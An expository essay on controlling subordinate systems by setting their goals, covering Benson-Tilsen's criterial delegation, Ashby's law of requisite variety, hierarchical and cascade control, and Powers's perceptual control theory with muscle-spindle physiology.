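# Control by setting goals and success criteria for subordinate systems

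## What is it to control something by giving it a goal?

One system can control another by setting a target, standard or task that the other pursues by its own means, rather than by directing each of its movements. A resident does this with a thermostat, an officer with a platoon, a regulator with an industry, and an AI agent with another agent to which it has handed part of a job. Here, the system that sets the target is the *superior* and the system that pursues it is the *subordinate*. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. It has since spread to management, psychology and AI research.

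Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), on a book by the control theorist William Powers, presents the household thermostat as the classic control system. A resident sets the dial to the temperature she wants, without knowing, or needing to know, when the heater will run. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room gets colder than the setting and off when the room has warmed up again. The heater therefore runs more if somebody opens a window on a cold day and less if guests warm the room.

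Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2022), in *Control*, set out a vocabulary for this sort of steering. In the comments under his essay, Richard Kennaway listed five things that must be present before anything counts as control. With the thermostat filled in (Kennaway left that as an exercise), they are:

- a variable that the system controls: the temperature of the room;
- a means of sensing it: the thermometer;
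- a reference value for it: the setting of the dial;
- a range of actions that influence it: heater on, heater off;
- a rule that picks an action, given the reference value and the sensed value, so that the action tends to shrink the difference: heat when the room is colder than the dial.

The thermostat's repeated cycle of sensing, comparing and acting is the *control loop*. Information about results, here the thermometer's reading, is *feedback*. An outside influence that would move the room away from the setting, such as the open window, is a *disturbance*. Engineers also call the reference value a set point; "target" can stand for either term. The resident adjusts only one of the five parts, the target. By moving the dial, she changes what the thermometer, the heater and the switching rule will do all night without altering them.

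### Criteria and goals

Benson-Tilsen wants to lay the groundwork for asking what determines the directions in which a mind ends up pushing the world. He prefers the word "control" to "values" because talk of values brings in assumptions, such as that a mind has fixed final aims or that the direction it pushes in must be represented somewhere inside it. He calls the things involved "elements", a term broad enough to include a hunger, a computer program and a general. He offers four rough definitions of control (an element makes another do something; it determines how an assembly of elements behaves; it modifies another's state; it selects something according to a criterion), but he is not satisfied with any of them. The narrower terms he introduces later are better defined and don't depend on a settled general definition.

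He starts from what he calls transmission, in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. For example, a general gives orders to a commander, who gives orders to privates. Similarly, hunger activates a route finder, which retrieves the memory of where the restaurants are. Speeding up a piece of code involves almost no transmission, because the faster code still does what the slower code did.

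*Criterial delegation* is a type of transmission in which a controller controls a subordinate element by setting a criterion that the element will apply when it controls other things. A criterion is any test that the subordinate uses to select among options, such as a pass mark, threshold or target. The subordinate must have criteria and apply them, so a hammer cannot be controlled this way.

*Goal delegation* is criterial delegation in which the criterion is a goal. The superior controls an outcome by making it the target of the subordinate's own control. Benson-Tilsen adds that the subordinate needs some breadth, meaning control across different domains. Otherwise "goal" would mean no more than "search criterion".

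This is why turning up a thermostat is criterial delegation and not goal delegation. The dial sets an outcome, and the thermostat brings it about, but only by operating one switch. If the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling to it, whereas a house guest asked to keep the place warm might shut the window, light a fire or call a repairman. A narrow search is limited in the same way. A program that looks through a list of flights for one under a certain price can test each flight, but it has nothing else to try when the list runs out.

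His other example, the quantilizer, falls short for a different reason. A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that picks at random among the options above some cut-off, rather than always taking the one with the highest expected value. Moving the cut-off changes how selective the agent is but not how it ranks the options, so it still favors the same outcomes, only more or less strongly. A quantilizer could be very broad and have a goal in the full sense, but moving its cut-off still wouldn't be a way of giving it that goal.

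Breadth comes in degrees, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't specify how much a system needs before the word "goal" applies. A heating controller that can also close the blinds and send an alert has more breadth than the dial on the wall and much less than the house guest. The exact threshold probably matters little. The number of different things the subordinate can do about an obstacle matters in practice, because it determines how much the superior can leave out of the instruction.

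### Why the superior is only mostly superior

*Cybernetic control* is Benson-Tilsen's name for a combination that he thinks is common in the world: one element criterially delegates to another and is also mostly superior to it. ("Cybernetic" goes back to a word for steering and is a relative of "govern".) Superiority in his sense isn't rank. It means that one element's control is higher than the other's along several dimensions:

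- amplitude, the force of the control;
- breadth, the range of different domains that it reaches;
- depth, the number of elements or levels through which it passes;
- creativity, which he took up in an earlier essay;
- externality, or how far it controls things outside itself (a mental picture of a rock, left to itself, controls nothing else);
- "pursuantness", the tendency to go and find new ways of acting when the familiar ones fail, as opposed to waiting for an opportunity to turn up.

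Amplitude is different from the power to determine an outcome. Suppose the resident sets the thermostat very high and also switches on a window air conditioner. The room still gets hot, but the furnace has to work noticeably harder. So the air conditioner has real amplitude over the temperature but hardly any power to determine it.

Benson-Tilsen inconsistently puts amplitude on his list of dimensions and then, in the next sentence, names it among the properties he left off. What follows makes more sense if amplitude is on the list. He says that the superior is only *mostly* superior because otherwise there would be no point in delegating. In the central case, he says, the exception is amplitude, which the subordinate has more of for some narrow set of kinds of control. Amplitude can be an exception only if it counts towards superiority.

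The resident fits the pattern. She is more capable than the thermostat and its heater in nearly every way. She can put on a sweater, insulate the attic or move somewhere warmer, but she can't produce heat like a furnace, so she needs the machine for that.

Taken strictly, though, "no point in delegating" is too strong. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by handing over the typing, because she can spend that time on legal work. The claim could still hold if the superior's shortage of time counts as a shortage of amplitude, and he might say it does. Either way, the subordinate has to supply something the superior is short of, whether force or time.

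Benson-Tilsen holds that being superior makes it easier and more effective to delegate by criteria. He thinks this explains why superiority and delegation by criteria so often occur together, and why superiors sometimes try to keep their subordinates weak. He adds that a weaker subordinate often needs a steady supply of new information and new settings from its superior.

### What falls inside and what falls outside

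Benson-Tilsen's varied examples of cybernetic control each extend the idea in a different way. He mostly lists them without explanation, so we have to infer from his definitions why each one counts.

A homeostat is any simple system that holds a variable steady, such as a thermostat. We can control it by setting its target, and it needs only a feedback loop and that criterion to work, without understanding anything. We can control a search by setting its success criterion, and a search doesn't have to hold anything steady. It runs through candidates and returns one that passes. Giving a subgoal to a subagent, an agent that carries out part of another agent's task, involves goal delegation, because the subagent can choose among quite different means and may set criteria for others.

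Orders are given to people, and the person giving them is less obviously superior to those who receive them. A private may well be more inventive than the general. The general's control is broader and deeper because a whole army passes his orders along, so his superiority comes more from his position than from his personal qualities.

A regulated or subsidized industry is the hardest case to fit. The subordinate is a group of firms with no single control to adjust, and the firms already have an aim, profit, which the regulator didn't set and mostly can't change. A product standard gives the firms another test to apply, but a subsidy only changes which options pass the test they already use, so a subsidy counts as criterial delegation only on a generous reading. A regulator also may not be even mostly superior to an industry that knows its own business far better, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't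 argue that it is.

His non-examples make the boundary clearer. He says that coming to understand how something works is control, but not cybernetic control. The new idea may later help to control other thoughts, but it won't do so by criteria that came from whatever drove the effort to understand, so producing the idea isn't the same as delegating to it.

Designing a car is also mostly not cybernetic control, because the car doesn't control anything. Engineering limits the word "control" in a similar way. Stevens writes in *Control Systems in Engineering, Nature and Society* that a control system's purpose is to modify how a process behaves without physically modifying the process, whereas a car designer makes physical changes. But Benson-Tilsen notes that car design includes some cybernetic control. When the designer chooses the axle's thickness with manufacturing in mind, that thickness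 becomes a target for the lathe, so the decision is cybernetic control of the factory as well as ordinary design of the car.

We can take this further than he does. Stevens counts a car's cruise control among everyday control systems, and it applies a criterion, the speed that the driver sets. So "the car doesn't control anything" is true of the axle but not of the cruise control. To decide what in the car controls something, we have to ask of each part whether it applies a criterion that somebody else set.

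The last non-example is making a request of a free person. A friend meets every requirement on the receiving side: he has goals and plenty of breadth, and could pursue your aim better than you would. Benson-Tilsen rules the case out because the friend can refuse and you aren't superior to him, two facts that Benson-Tilsen takes to be related.

The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin (1991), in *Command*, defined a command as a message that changes the set of actions possible for its receiver, and in the limiting case leaves the receiver no choice. A request leaves that set roughly unchanged. Turchin and Heylighen (1996), in *Special Cases of Control*, call a symmetric interaction between two control systems communication if neither has a fixed goal in the exchange, conflict if their goals differ, and cooperation if their goals are the same, as when a friend agrees to help you move house.

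Some cases fall awkwardly in between, such as the employee whose boss asks for a "favour". She can refuse, but refusing has bad consequences for her. Benson-Tilsen concedes that he hasn't fully distinguished being superior from actually using one's capacity to threaten, and the distinction matters in cases like this.

### Is control just what control systems do?

Benson-Tilsen opens his essay by saying that he doesn't know how to define control. Kennaway says in a comment that he does, and defines it as what control systems do, which is to hold some measurable property at or near a reference value despite other influences that would change it.

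He then tests the rough definitions against cases. Ice that freezes in a crack splits a rock, but it doesn't control the rock. Slate workers who leave slabs out in the winter so that the frost will split them are controlling the slate, since they do whatever it takes to get it into the form they want. An avalanche determines what happens to a village but doesn't control it, because the avalanche wouldn't change course if the village lay slightly off its path. He allows that selection by a criterion is part of the idea, but control also requires that the thing selected be an action and that the criterion be whether the action brings the variable closer to its reference value.

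Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, had already drawn the distinction that Kennaway relies on here. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley comes to rest in a stable place, and in a weak sense the valley's shape controls it. Control in the engineer's sense would be as if the ball stayed at one spot on the slope while the valley changed shape under it. Joslyn argues that if stability were enough, every stable form in the universe would count as a result of control, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. This seems right as an objection to Benson-Tilsen's first three rough definitions.

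Benson-Tilsen says no. He finds the notion fine as far as it goes, but it doesn't answer his question about what determines the directions in which a mind pushes. Kennaway answers that the mind's purposes, from quenching thirst to grand political ideals, determine those directions, and that these purposes are the reference values of the mind's control systems. Benson-Tilsen says that would work if we knew that a mind is made up of control systems, where their reference points are, and how they combine, but nobody does. Even then, we would want to know where a reference point comes from and where the mind gets the language it uses to state it.

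In the theory Kennaway describes, mind and body consist of very many control systems arranged in layers. The output of each layer supplies the reference values for the one below, down to muscles and biochemistry at the bottom. Kennaway says the upper layers are speculative, and he knows of no conjecture about how the whole hierarchy gets built as an organism develops.

He says the theory isn't his own, and it matches the one that Powers (1989) put forward for organisms in general in *Living Control Systems*. Richard Marken's foreword to that book mentions a tool that bears on the quarrel, a "test for the controlled variable", which is used to find out which of the many things an organism affects it is actually controlling. The idea behind the test is clear enough from Marken's definition, quoted by Joslyn, that a variable is under control if it stays stable despite factors that should make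 it vary. The tester disturbs the variable and checks whether something counteracts the disturbance.

Benson-Tilsen's demand that one be able to look at a mind and point to the reference value can be partly met, because an experimenter can sometimes find the value at which a system holds a variable. That does not show what set the value. In a hierarchy, the layer above sets it, so the same question arises at each layer up to the top, where no higher layer can answer it. Kennaway's five parts describe a subordinate very well, but they take the reference value as given, and supplying that value is what a superior does.

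Kennaway and Benson-Tilsen also differ on whether a one-off search with a success criterion is control. Kennaway's definition excludes it because it has no variable to hold steady against disturbances, while Benson-Tilsen includes it. The broader scope is more useful for studying delegation, since a superior can misjudge a search's success criterion just as easily as a variable's target value.

### A relation or an ability

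*Control*, a 1996 entry by Turchin and three colleagues in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of cybernetic philosophy, gives a more abstract definition. It describes a controller and a controlled system that act on each other unequally. The controller may change the controlled system's state in any way, including destroying it, but the controlled system can affect the controller only by changing the controller's representation of it. The two actions still form a closed loop, because the controller acts, perceives the result, compares it with a goal and acts again. The goal is normally an identifiable part of the controller, but it may be built into the whole so thoroughly that it can't be picked out. The entry treats mutual control as two of these one-way relations combined.

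The resident and her thermostat fit the basic scheme. She can turn the dial or take the device off the wall, while the thermostat can affect her only through its display and the warmth she feels. But the scheme puts a goal in the controller and doesn't specify whether the controlled system has one. To describe criterial delegation, we have to chain two copies of the scheme, so that the thermostat is the controlled system in one and the controller of the room in the other. This is not a serious objection, because the scheme was meant as a building unit for larger systems.

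The scheme doesn't distinguish setting a criterion from simply pushing the system. An earlier formulation, Turchin's *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands* (1991), does make this distinction. In it, a controller receives statements from the controlled system and sends it commands. But Turchin remarks that the difference between commanding and intervening directly is relative, because it depends on how one divides up the systems. A driver can be described as turning the wheels of her car or as sending them commands through the steering wheel. Benson-Tilsen's condition is firmer because it depends on whether the controlled system applies a criterion, which the front wheels don't.

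Heylighen and Joslyn (1996), in *Other Definitions of Control*, claimed that the alternatives they listed were all equivalent to the asymmetric scheme or special cases of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that is neither. It defines control as the ability to "set and get goals", which means setting goals that one could plausibly attain and that wouldn't come about anyway, and then attaining them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, or whether they win a fair lottery, because nobody can do that reliably.

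Chin and colleagues came to this through the debate on losing control of AI, where, they complain, people rarely say what we would lose. They object that the picture of a controller and a thing under control hides the act of setting the goal and assumes an asymmetry that may not exist. Joslyn had said the reverse, that control is always exerted over something and is "necessarily relational". Chin and colleagues answer this kind of view with the example of a farmer who has plenty of influence over his fields and a great harvest, but stays hungry because he can't cook.

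In place of the pair they put an *entity*, which sets goals, and a *system*, which the entity uses to achieve them, and they let the two overlap to any degree. The thermostat is all system. It has no goals of its own, so the person who set it is in control of the temperature and the thermostat isn't in control of anything. (Kennaway would say that the thermostat controls the temperature. There is no real contradiction, since he is describing what the device does and they are asking whose goal it serves.)

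Their delivery company example is more complicated. The company sets the routes and schedule, but the driver is an entity too, and he decides how to drive and unload the parcels. The company doesn't control his movements directly and can't change his goals at will. Instead, it uses constraints and incentives, such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target. His goals need to agree with the company's only where they interact, so it doesn't matter to the company whether he wants to learn the guitar after work.

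Chin and colleagues' account of control differs from Benson-Tilsen's when delegation works but the goal isn't met. Suppose the resident sets her dial during a blizzard. The thermostat applies the setting and the heater runs without a break, but the room stays cold because the heater is too weak. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, the cybernetic control is intact, since she set a criterion and the thermostat is applying it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, she isn't in control of the temperature. Similarly, a delivery company whose drivers all keep to their assigned routes on the day a bridge closes is still steering its drivers, even though the parcels are late. A person can also achieve a goal without a subordinate, as a man does when he cooks his own dinner.

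## Why set a target instead of directing every action?

A cook can adjust the flame under his own dinner, but he can't run a restaurant kitchen that way because he can't watch twenty pans at once. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described such limits mathematically and showed what a superior gains by setting a target instead of directing every action. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wrote the book mainly for biologists, and most of the argument requires little more than counting.

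### A game with three disturbances

He begins with a two-player game. D, the disturbance, moves first by picking a row of the table below. R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, E.

| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D plays 1 | b | a | c |
| D plays 2 | a | c | b |
| D plays 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants an *a*, R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and D cannot prevent that outcome. R could get *b* or *c* just as reliably, since every row contains all three letters.

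Ashby then adds a controller, C, who names the outcome that R must aim for. C is the superior here and R the subordinate. R now needs a rule for each target that C might name:

| C names | Reply to 1 | Reply to 2 | Reply to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | β | α | γ |
| b | α | γ | β |
| c | γ | β | α |

If the regulator R works perfectly, the controller C has complete control of the outcome E. When C sets the target *a*, E is *a* whatever the disturbance D does. When C sets *a, b, a, c, c, a* over six rounds, E follows that sequence exactly. Ashby also describes this as communication, in which C sends a message to E through R, and D is noise. R transmits everything from C and nothing from D.

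The table of rules shows how much work C avoids by setting a target. Suppose C wants a hundred *a*'s in a row. C can name that target by sending one letter. To direct R's moves instead, C would have to see each of D's hundred moves, look up the right reply and send it in time. C would also have to know the first table. If C only names targets, it doesn't need to know which disturbances exist or what R can do about them. Similarly, the resident can set her thermostat without knowing what will disturb the temperature or how the thermostat can respond.

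How many messages C saves by setting a target depends on how often it changes the target. If C asks for a different letter every round, it sends as many messages as it would by dictating every move, though it still doesn't have to watch D.

Ashby gives a test for how good a regulator is. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two thermostatically controlled water baths. He runs each for a day against similar disturbances and compares the temperature records. The better bath is the one where he can learn less about the disturbances from its record. Similarly, someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is like outside.

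### When R has too few responses

Without the γ column, R can still get *a* against 1 and 2 but not against 3, where the only outcomes left are *c* and *b*. Likewise, R can't get *b* against 2 or *c* against 1. If D plays all three rows equally often, C gets the outcome it names two times out of three. If β is also removed, R can only play α, so D alone determines whether the outcome is *b*, *a* or *c*. C's orders then make no difference, even if R is willing to carry them out.

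C can recover some of the loss by setting a looser target. With α and β available, R can always deliver "*a* or *b*", or either of the other two pairs. So a weaker subordinate can still meet a looser target with certainty. Many practical targets are loose in this way, such as that for Ashby's water bath, which only has to stay between 36 and 37 degrees.

The general rule is Ashby's *law of requisite variety*. Variety is the number of distinct states that something can take, or the logarithm of that number. Suppose a table has *r* rows for D's disturbances and *c* columns for R's responses, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. R can then use any given outcome against at most *c* disturbances, so it can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. With nine disturbances and three responses, R can't get below three different outcomes.

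If we measure variety in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator)

In bits, the example with nine disturbances and three responses gives 3.17 − 1.58, or about 1.58, the base-2 logarithm of three. Ashby's slogan for the law is "only variety can destroy variety". The law sets a minimum for the variety of outcomes, but R may not be able to reach it if its responses are the wrong ones, however many it has.

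Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law a "limited tautology" and warned that designers who take it for an empirical truth may overlook good options. Ashby would have accepted that description, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three can't. The practical difficulty is that many real situations don't meet the condition about repeated outcomes.

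Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with quite a complex environment using only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. This counts against the slogan more than against the theorem, because Ashby extended the theorem to tables in which outcomes repeat. If each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum falls by the logarithm of *k*. In effect, the surroundings absorb some of the variety, as a tortoise's shell makes many different blows and bites nearly harmless without any response from the tortoise. A superior can therefore manage with a subordinate that has few responses if the surroundings absorb enough of the variety.

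### What delegation saves

The limit also applies to a superior that tries to do all the regulating alone. Ashby concluded that under Ashby's law, Hitler, whose control over Germany people commonly described as total, had only one man-power with which to regulate the country. He added that the future would have to test this claim, and that its main virtue for now was being exact. But superiors do seem to get much more done than one person could, and Ashby's last chapter, on amplifying regulation, explains how this can be consistent with the law.

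His main example is a water bath that needs 100 temperature corrections a day for a year. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, which is one bit, so the year requires 36,500 bits. The owner could probably make all these choices himself, but it would be inconvenient. Suppose that making a thermostat instead takes him 1,000 bits of selection, such as picking the right components from all those available and finding an arrangement that works. The thermostat then makes the 36,500 bits of choices for him, about 36 times the selection he did to build it.

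Ashby chose both figures for illustration, so the number 36 has no special significance. At 100 corrections a day, the thermostat makes up for the work of building it after ten days, and by the end of the second year the gain has reached 73. The gain depends on similar disturbances recurring, and Ashby says explicitly that there may be none. A practical person compares the work of making the machine with the work of doing the job, and if the owner needs the bath for only one afternoon, adjusting it by hand makes more sense.

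The 1,000 bits go into building a regulator, and setting its target is a separate step. Once a thermostat has a dial, choosing a new target from 32 settings takes only five bits. Similarly, a restaurant owner who hires a trained cook avoids most of the work of building a regulator, because someone else has already done the training.

In Ashby's other main example, twenty men must keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. Each room has controls, but a hundred rooms per man may be too many to adjust by hand as the weather changes. If air-conditioners are available, the men can work as mechanics, maintaining the machines that keep the rooms steady. Dividing the work into two stages like this may make an otherwise impossible job possible.

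The extra regulation gained by setting a target has to come from somewhere other than whoever sets it. Ashby compares this to a crane, whose driver lifts a locomotive by moving a handle. The power comes from coal or some other source, and the driver only directs it. The law of requisite variety rules out magnifying regulation directly, just as the conservation of energy rules out magnifying power directly.

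With the air-conditioners, some of the extra comes from the people who designed and manufactured them, and the rest comes from the rooms. Each machine reads the temperature and humidity of its own room directly, so the readings never have to pass through a mechanic. This seems to be the main reason superiors delegate. A superior who directs every action has to take in all the information those actions depend on, and becomes the system's bottleneck. In one exercise, Ashby asks whether a general's ten signallers could bring him enough information to direct every action. By setting a target, the superior lets the subordinate use information that the superior never receives.

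Ashby thinks mammals develop in a similar way. Genes have a limited capacity and can't specify a response to everything an animal will meet. Instead they produce a brain that learns from its surroundings, so the adult regulates better than the genes alone would allow. A regulator's capacity therefore isn't limited by the capacity of whatever produced it, which helps a superior as long as the subordinate obeys.

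### What the result takes for granted

Ashby builds obedience into the setup by introducing C as someone "whom R must obey". In the game, R has no aims of its own and no reason to refuse.

R also has to understand the target. Suppose R mistakes C's *a* for a *b*. Then C asks for *a* and gets *b* every time, because R can counter any disturbance. An R that could only play α would at least produce an *a* whenever D played 2. So skill in the subordinate makes a misunderstanding worse, or at least more consistent. In the game, C says a letter that R already knows, and Ashby leaves aside how a real device takes in its target.

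The target must also be one that R can reach. Ashby gives another table, with five disturbances and four responses, in which R can always get an *a* but can't always get a *b*. The table contains no *c*, so R will always fail if C sets *c* as the target.

The result also assumes that C knows what it wants. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats the goal throughout as already settled by outside considerations, and deals only with how to achieve it. The result shows that C can achieve any target it sets if R is perfect, but not that C will choose the right target.

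Finally, a perfect regulator must detect a disturbance in time to act on it. A thermostat can't do this: when somebody brings a cold flask to put in a water bath, the thermostat does nothing until the water begins to cool. Ashby calls this kind of regulator error-controlled and proves that it can never be perfect. It detects disturbances only through the errors they cause, so removing every error would also remove the information it needs to act. Even with the best thermostat of this kind, the resident's control over her room is therefore only approximate. That is usually good enough, since a room half a degree too cold does her no harm.

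Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, contrast error control with regulation that responds to the cause of the error. A center in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat if the blood cools, but this slower mechanism is only a reserve. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold first, so the temperature in its brain rises without falling beforehand.

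The theorem in their title is narrower than it sounds. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, and prove that the simplest optimal regulator has one definite response for each state of the system it regulates. "Model" here just means such a mapping from states to responses, and each row of C's table of rules is an example. Something must have the mapping for the outcome to stay fixed, and delegation allows C to leave it to R.

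### How many levels?

The chain can have more than two stages. Ashby remarks that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to be regulating the two thousand rooms at a third level. The Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin studied how many levels a system needs. Writing as Aulin-Ahmavaara (1979), he extended Ashby's theory of amplifying regulation to social hierarchies in *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy*. Joslyn (1993), in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, quotes the resulting law that the weaker and more uncertain the available regulators are on average, the more hierarchy an organization needs to get the same result. Aulin added that hierarchy can make up for a lack of ability only "to a certain extent".

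According to Principia Cybernetica's *Control hierarchy*, a control loop reduces the variation that reaches it but usually doesn't remove all of it. A second loop above it can deal with some of what is left by changing the first loop's target. For example, an infrared sensor can detect whether anyone is in the room and set the thermostat higher or lower accordingly.

Suppose, for illustration, that each level lets through a tenth of the variation that reaches it. Two levels then reduce the variation to a hundredth. If each level lets through half, it takes seven levels to do at least as well. This calculation favors hierarchy because it assumes that each new level can work on exactly what the others missed.

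According to *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy; the Sociocybernetics of Arvid Aulin*, Aulin concluded from his law that the more a society produces per head, the less hierarchy it needs, so democracy flourishes as the economy grows. The reasoning about loops doesn't establish this without the further premise that production per head is a good measure of how well people can regulate their own affairs. A society may also have a steep hierarchy for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as conquest.

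Extra levels can also delay or garble messages, since reports going up and orders coming down have to pass through every level. Suppose each level passes on 95 percent of messages correctly. Two levels then deliver about 90 percent intact, and seven deliver about 70 percent. Less capable subordinates need more levels above them, which makes them harder to direct. Principia Cybernetica therefore recommends making each level as capable as possible and keeping the number of levels small. It suggests that organizations have been cutting levels of management because better education and technology have made each level more capable, though it offers no data for this.

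## How do machines and bodies take their targets from above?

An upper control loop often sets a lower loop a target that differs from the result the upper loop is meant to achieve. A two-level heating system shows why.

Suppose an inner controller runs a heater in proportion to its error, the gap between its target and the temperature of the room. For every degree of error, the heater gives off enough heat to keep the room K degrees warmer than it would otherwise be. The room settles at the temperature T where

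T = outside + K × (target − T)

and solving for T gives

T = (outside + K × target) / (1 + K)

If K is 9, the temperature outside is 0 °C and the target is 20, the room settles at 18. It can't reach 20, because the error there would be zero and the heater would be off. Powers calls K the error sensitivity, and points out that doubling it nearly halves the error but hardly changes the amount of action. With K at 18, the room settles at 18.9, so the error drops from 2 degrees to just over 1, while the warming from the heater rises only from 18 degrees to 18.9.

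Now suppose there is an outer controller with its own target of 20. It can only change the inner controller's target, which it has to set to 22.2 to bring the room to 20. It can find that number without the formula or an outdoor thermometer by adding the remaining shortfall to the inner target once an hour, after the room has settled. The first adjustment raises the inner target from 20 to 22, which brings the room to 19.8. The second raises it to 22.2, which brings the room within 0.02 degrees of 20.

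If the temperature outside falls to −10, the same inner target gives 19. The inner loop offsets nine of the ten degrees by itself, and the outer controller corrects the remaining degree by raising the inner target to 23.2 and then 23.3.

So the target passed down is a means of getting the wanted result, and the two can differ. A visitor who found the inner dial at 23.3 and concluded that the household likes its rooms that warm would be wrong by more than three degrees. He would also be wrong to think the inner controller had failed because the room never reaches 23.3. Similarly, an experimenter who finds a reference value in a mind, as Benson-Tilsen would like to, may only have found a setting that a higher level uses to get something else, and that setting will change whenever conditions do.

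### Cascade control

In cascade control, which is common in factories, one controller sets the target for another. For example, a tank of liquid may be heated by a steam jacket. The outer controller measures the liquid's temperature and sets a target for the steam flow. The inner controller measures the flow and adjusts the steam valve to meet that target. If the boiler pressure falls, the flow drops at once, and the inner controller opens the valve further within seconds, before the liquid cools. A single controller that measured only the liquid's temperature would not respond until that temperature had fallen.

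The inner loop must be several times faster than the outer one; three to five times is a common rule of thumb. The hourly adjustments to the heating worked because the room had settled before each one. If the outer controller instead added 2 degrees four times before the room began to respond, the inner target would climb to 28 and the room would warm toward 25. The outer controller would later cut the target just as quickly, and the room could swing above and below 20 for a long time.

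When the inner loop is fast enough, whoever sets its target hardly has to think about it. Powers, who learned to repair control systems during the Second World War, describes a gun whose operator sets the barrel's target position by turning a knob with two fingers. Anyone who pushes down on the barrel finds it as rigid as if it were set in concrete, though it would drop to the deck if someone cut the power. The operator can ignore the barrel's weight and concentrate on where to point it.

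A cascade behaves badly when the inner loop reaches its limit. Suppose the heater can't warm the room by more than 25 degrees. On a night of −10, the room gets no warmer than 15, and the outer controller adds the shortfall of 5 to the inner target every hour. These increases have no effect because the heater is already at full power. After ten hours the inner target has climbed from 22 to 72. When the temperature outside returns to 0, full heat takes the room to 25, and the outer controller starts lowering the inner target by 5 degrees an hour. The room stays at 25 until the ninth cut, which brings the inner target low enough to reduce the heating.

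Engineers call this *windup*. They usually prevent it by having the inner loop signal when it has reached its limit, which stops the outer loop from adding any more. The outer controller in the example measured the room but not the heater, so it raised the target even though the heater could do no more.

### Powers's hierarchy

Powers thought that the nervous system is built like a very large cascade. At the bottom he put some 600 to 800 loops, each controlling the strain in one tendon. A sensor sends a signal representing the strain to the spinal cord, where it is compared with a reference signal from higher up. The difference between them drives the muscle. If something outside the body changes the strain, the loop tightens or relaxes the muscle to restore it. A copy of the sensor's signal also travels to higher levels, which use such signals to form the perceptions they control.

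Only these lowest loops exert force, while the levels above them only send and receive signals. In Powers's account, pianists and skaters do everything they do by varying the references of the same few hundred loops. Principia Cybernetica describes a chain of goals in which each goal leads to the next, from surviving to staying hydrated, drinking a glass of water, bringing the glass to the lips and, at the lowest level, keeping the hand steady.

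In the steam-heated tank, one outer controller sets one inner target, whereas in Powers's hierarchy of the body, each tendon loop's reference is the weighted sum of signals from many second-level systems. The reference is therefore a compromise, and nobody could work out any one system's target from it. Powers also argues against signals that skip a level on the way down, because the skipped level would treat their effects as a disturbance and cancel them, as the gun's motor cancels a push on the barrel.

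In a tracking task, a person moves a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. Powers (2003), in *PCT and Engineering Control Theory*, reports that simulations of the loops in his perceptual control theory (PCT) often match a real person's performance to within one percent over a minute of continuous tracking. But he also notes that when the aim is to put the cursor exactly on the target, his model is mathematically the same as the one engineering psychologists had drawn up around 1950. A close fit on that task therefore can't favor his model over theirs.

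The older diagram and Powers's model differ when the person is trying to keep the cursor some distance to one side of the target, as a hunter aims ahead of a bird. The older diagram treats any distance as an error, while Powers's model puts the intended distance inside the person, where a higher level can set it. This is an advantage, though only for a single level.

He listed eleven kinds of perception, from intensities at the bottom through relationships to logical categories near the top, but thought that only the first two could plausibly be weighted sums of signals from below. He couldn't build a two-level simulation for most of the others because he didn't know how the brain computes the upper perception from the lower ones. "Perhaps someone else knows, but I don't," he wrote. The tracking results therefore support the claim that people act as control loops, but give much less support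 to his particular order of levels.

### Does the brain set a length for each muscle?

The lowest level is the easiest to check, because physiologists can record from its nerves. An early proposal concerned the *muscle spindle*, a stretch sensor among the main fibers of a muscle. When the muscle lengthens, the spindle fires faster, and a reflex through the spinal cord makes the muscle contract. The spindle also has its own tiny muscle fibers, with a separate nerve supply called *fusimotor*.

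The fusimotor nerves, which supply the muscle spindle separately, can change the spindle's signal without changing the pull of the muscle. The review *The evolution of muscle spindles* describes recordings from a duck's calf in which a full contraction unloaded the spindle and reduced its firing. Stronger stimulation, which also reached the fusimotor nerves, produced extra impulses with no change in tension.

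In 1953 the physiologist P. A. Merton proposed that the brain uses this supply to set the length of the muscle. To bend a finger, the brain would first tighten the spindle. The spindle would then fire as if the muscle were too long, and the reflex would shorten the muscle until the firing fell back. The brain would set the target by offsetting the sensor, and the spinal loop would contract the muscle without a direct command from the brain.

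If Merton was right, spindle firing should rise before the muscle becomes active. Vallbo (1971) tested this in *Muscle spindle response at the onset of isometric voluntary contractions in man* by inserting fine needle electrodes through the skin into the median nerve of awake people. Vallbo recorded from 31 single nerve fibers during more than 700 contractions of the muscles that bend the wrist and fingers. The firing regularly sped up after the muscle's electrical activity began, often 10 to 50 milliseconds later. Signals take about that much longer to go from the spinal cord through the spindle to the recording point than to go directly to the muscle, so the commands to the muscle and to its spindles probably leave the spinal cord together.

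Vallbo concluded that the spindle route doesn't start voluntary contractions. The brain drives the main muscle directly and tightens the spindle at about the same time, which keeps this sensor from going slack as the muscle shortens. Physiologists call the revised idea servo assistance because the spindle loop can still help correct a movement it didn't start.

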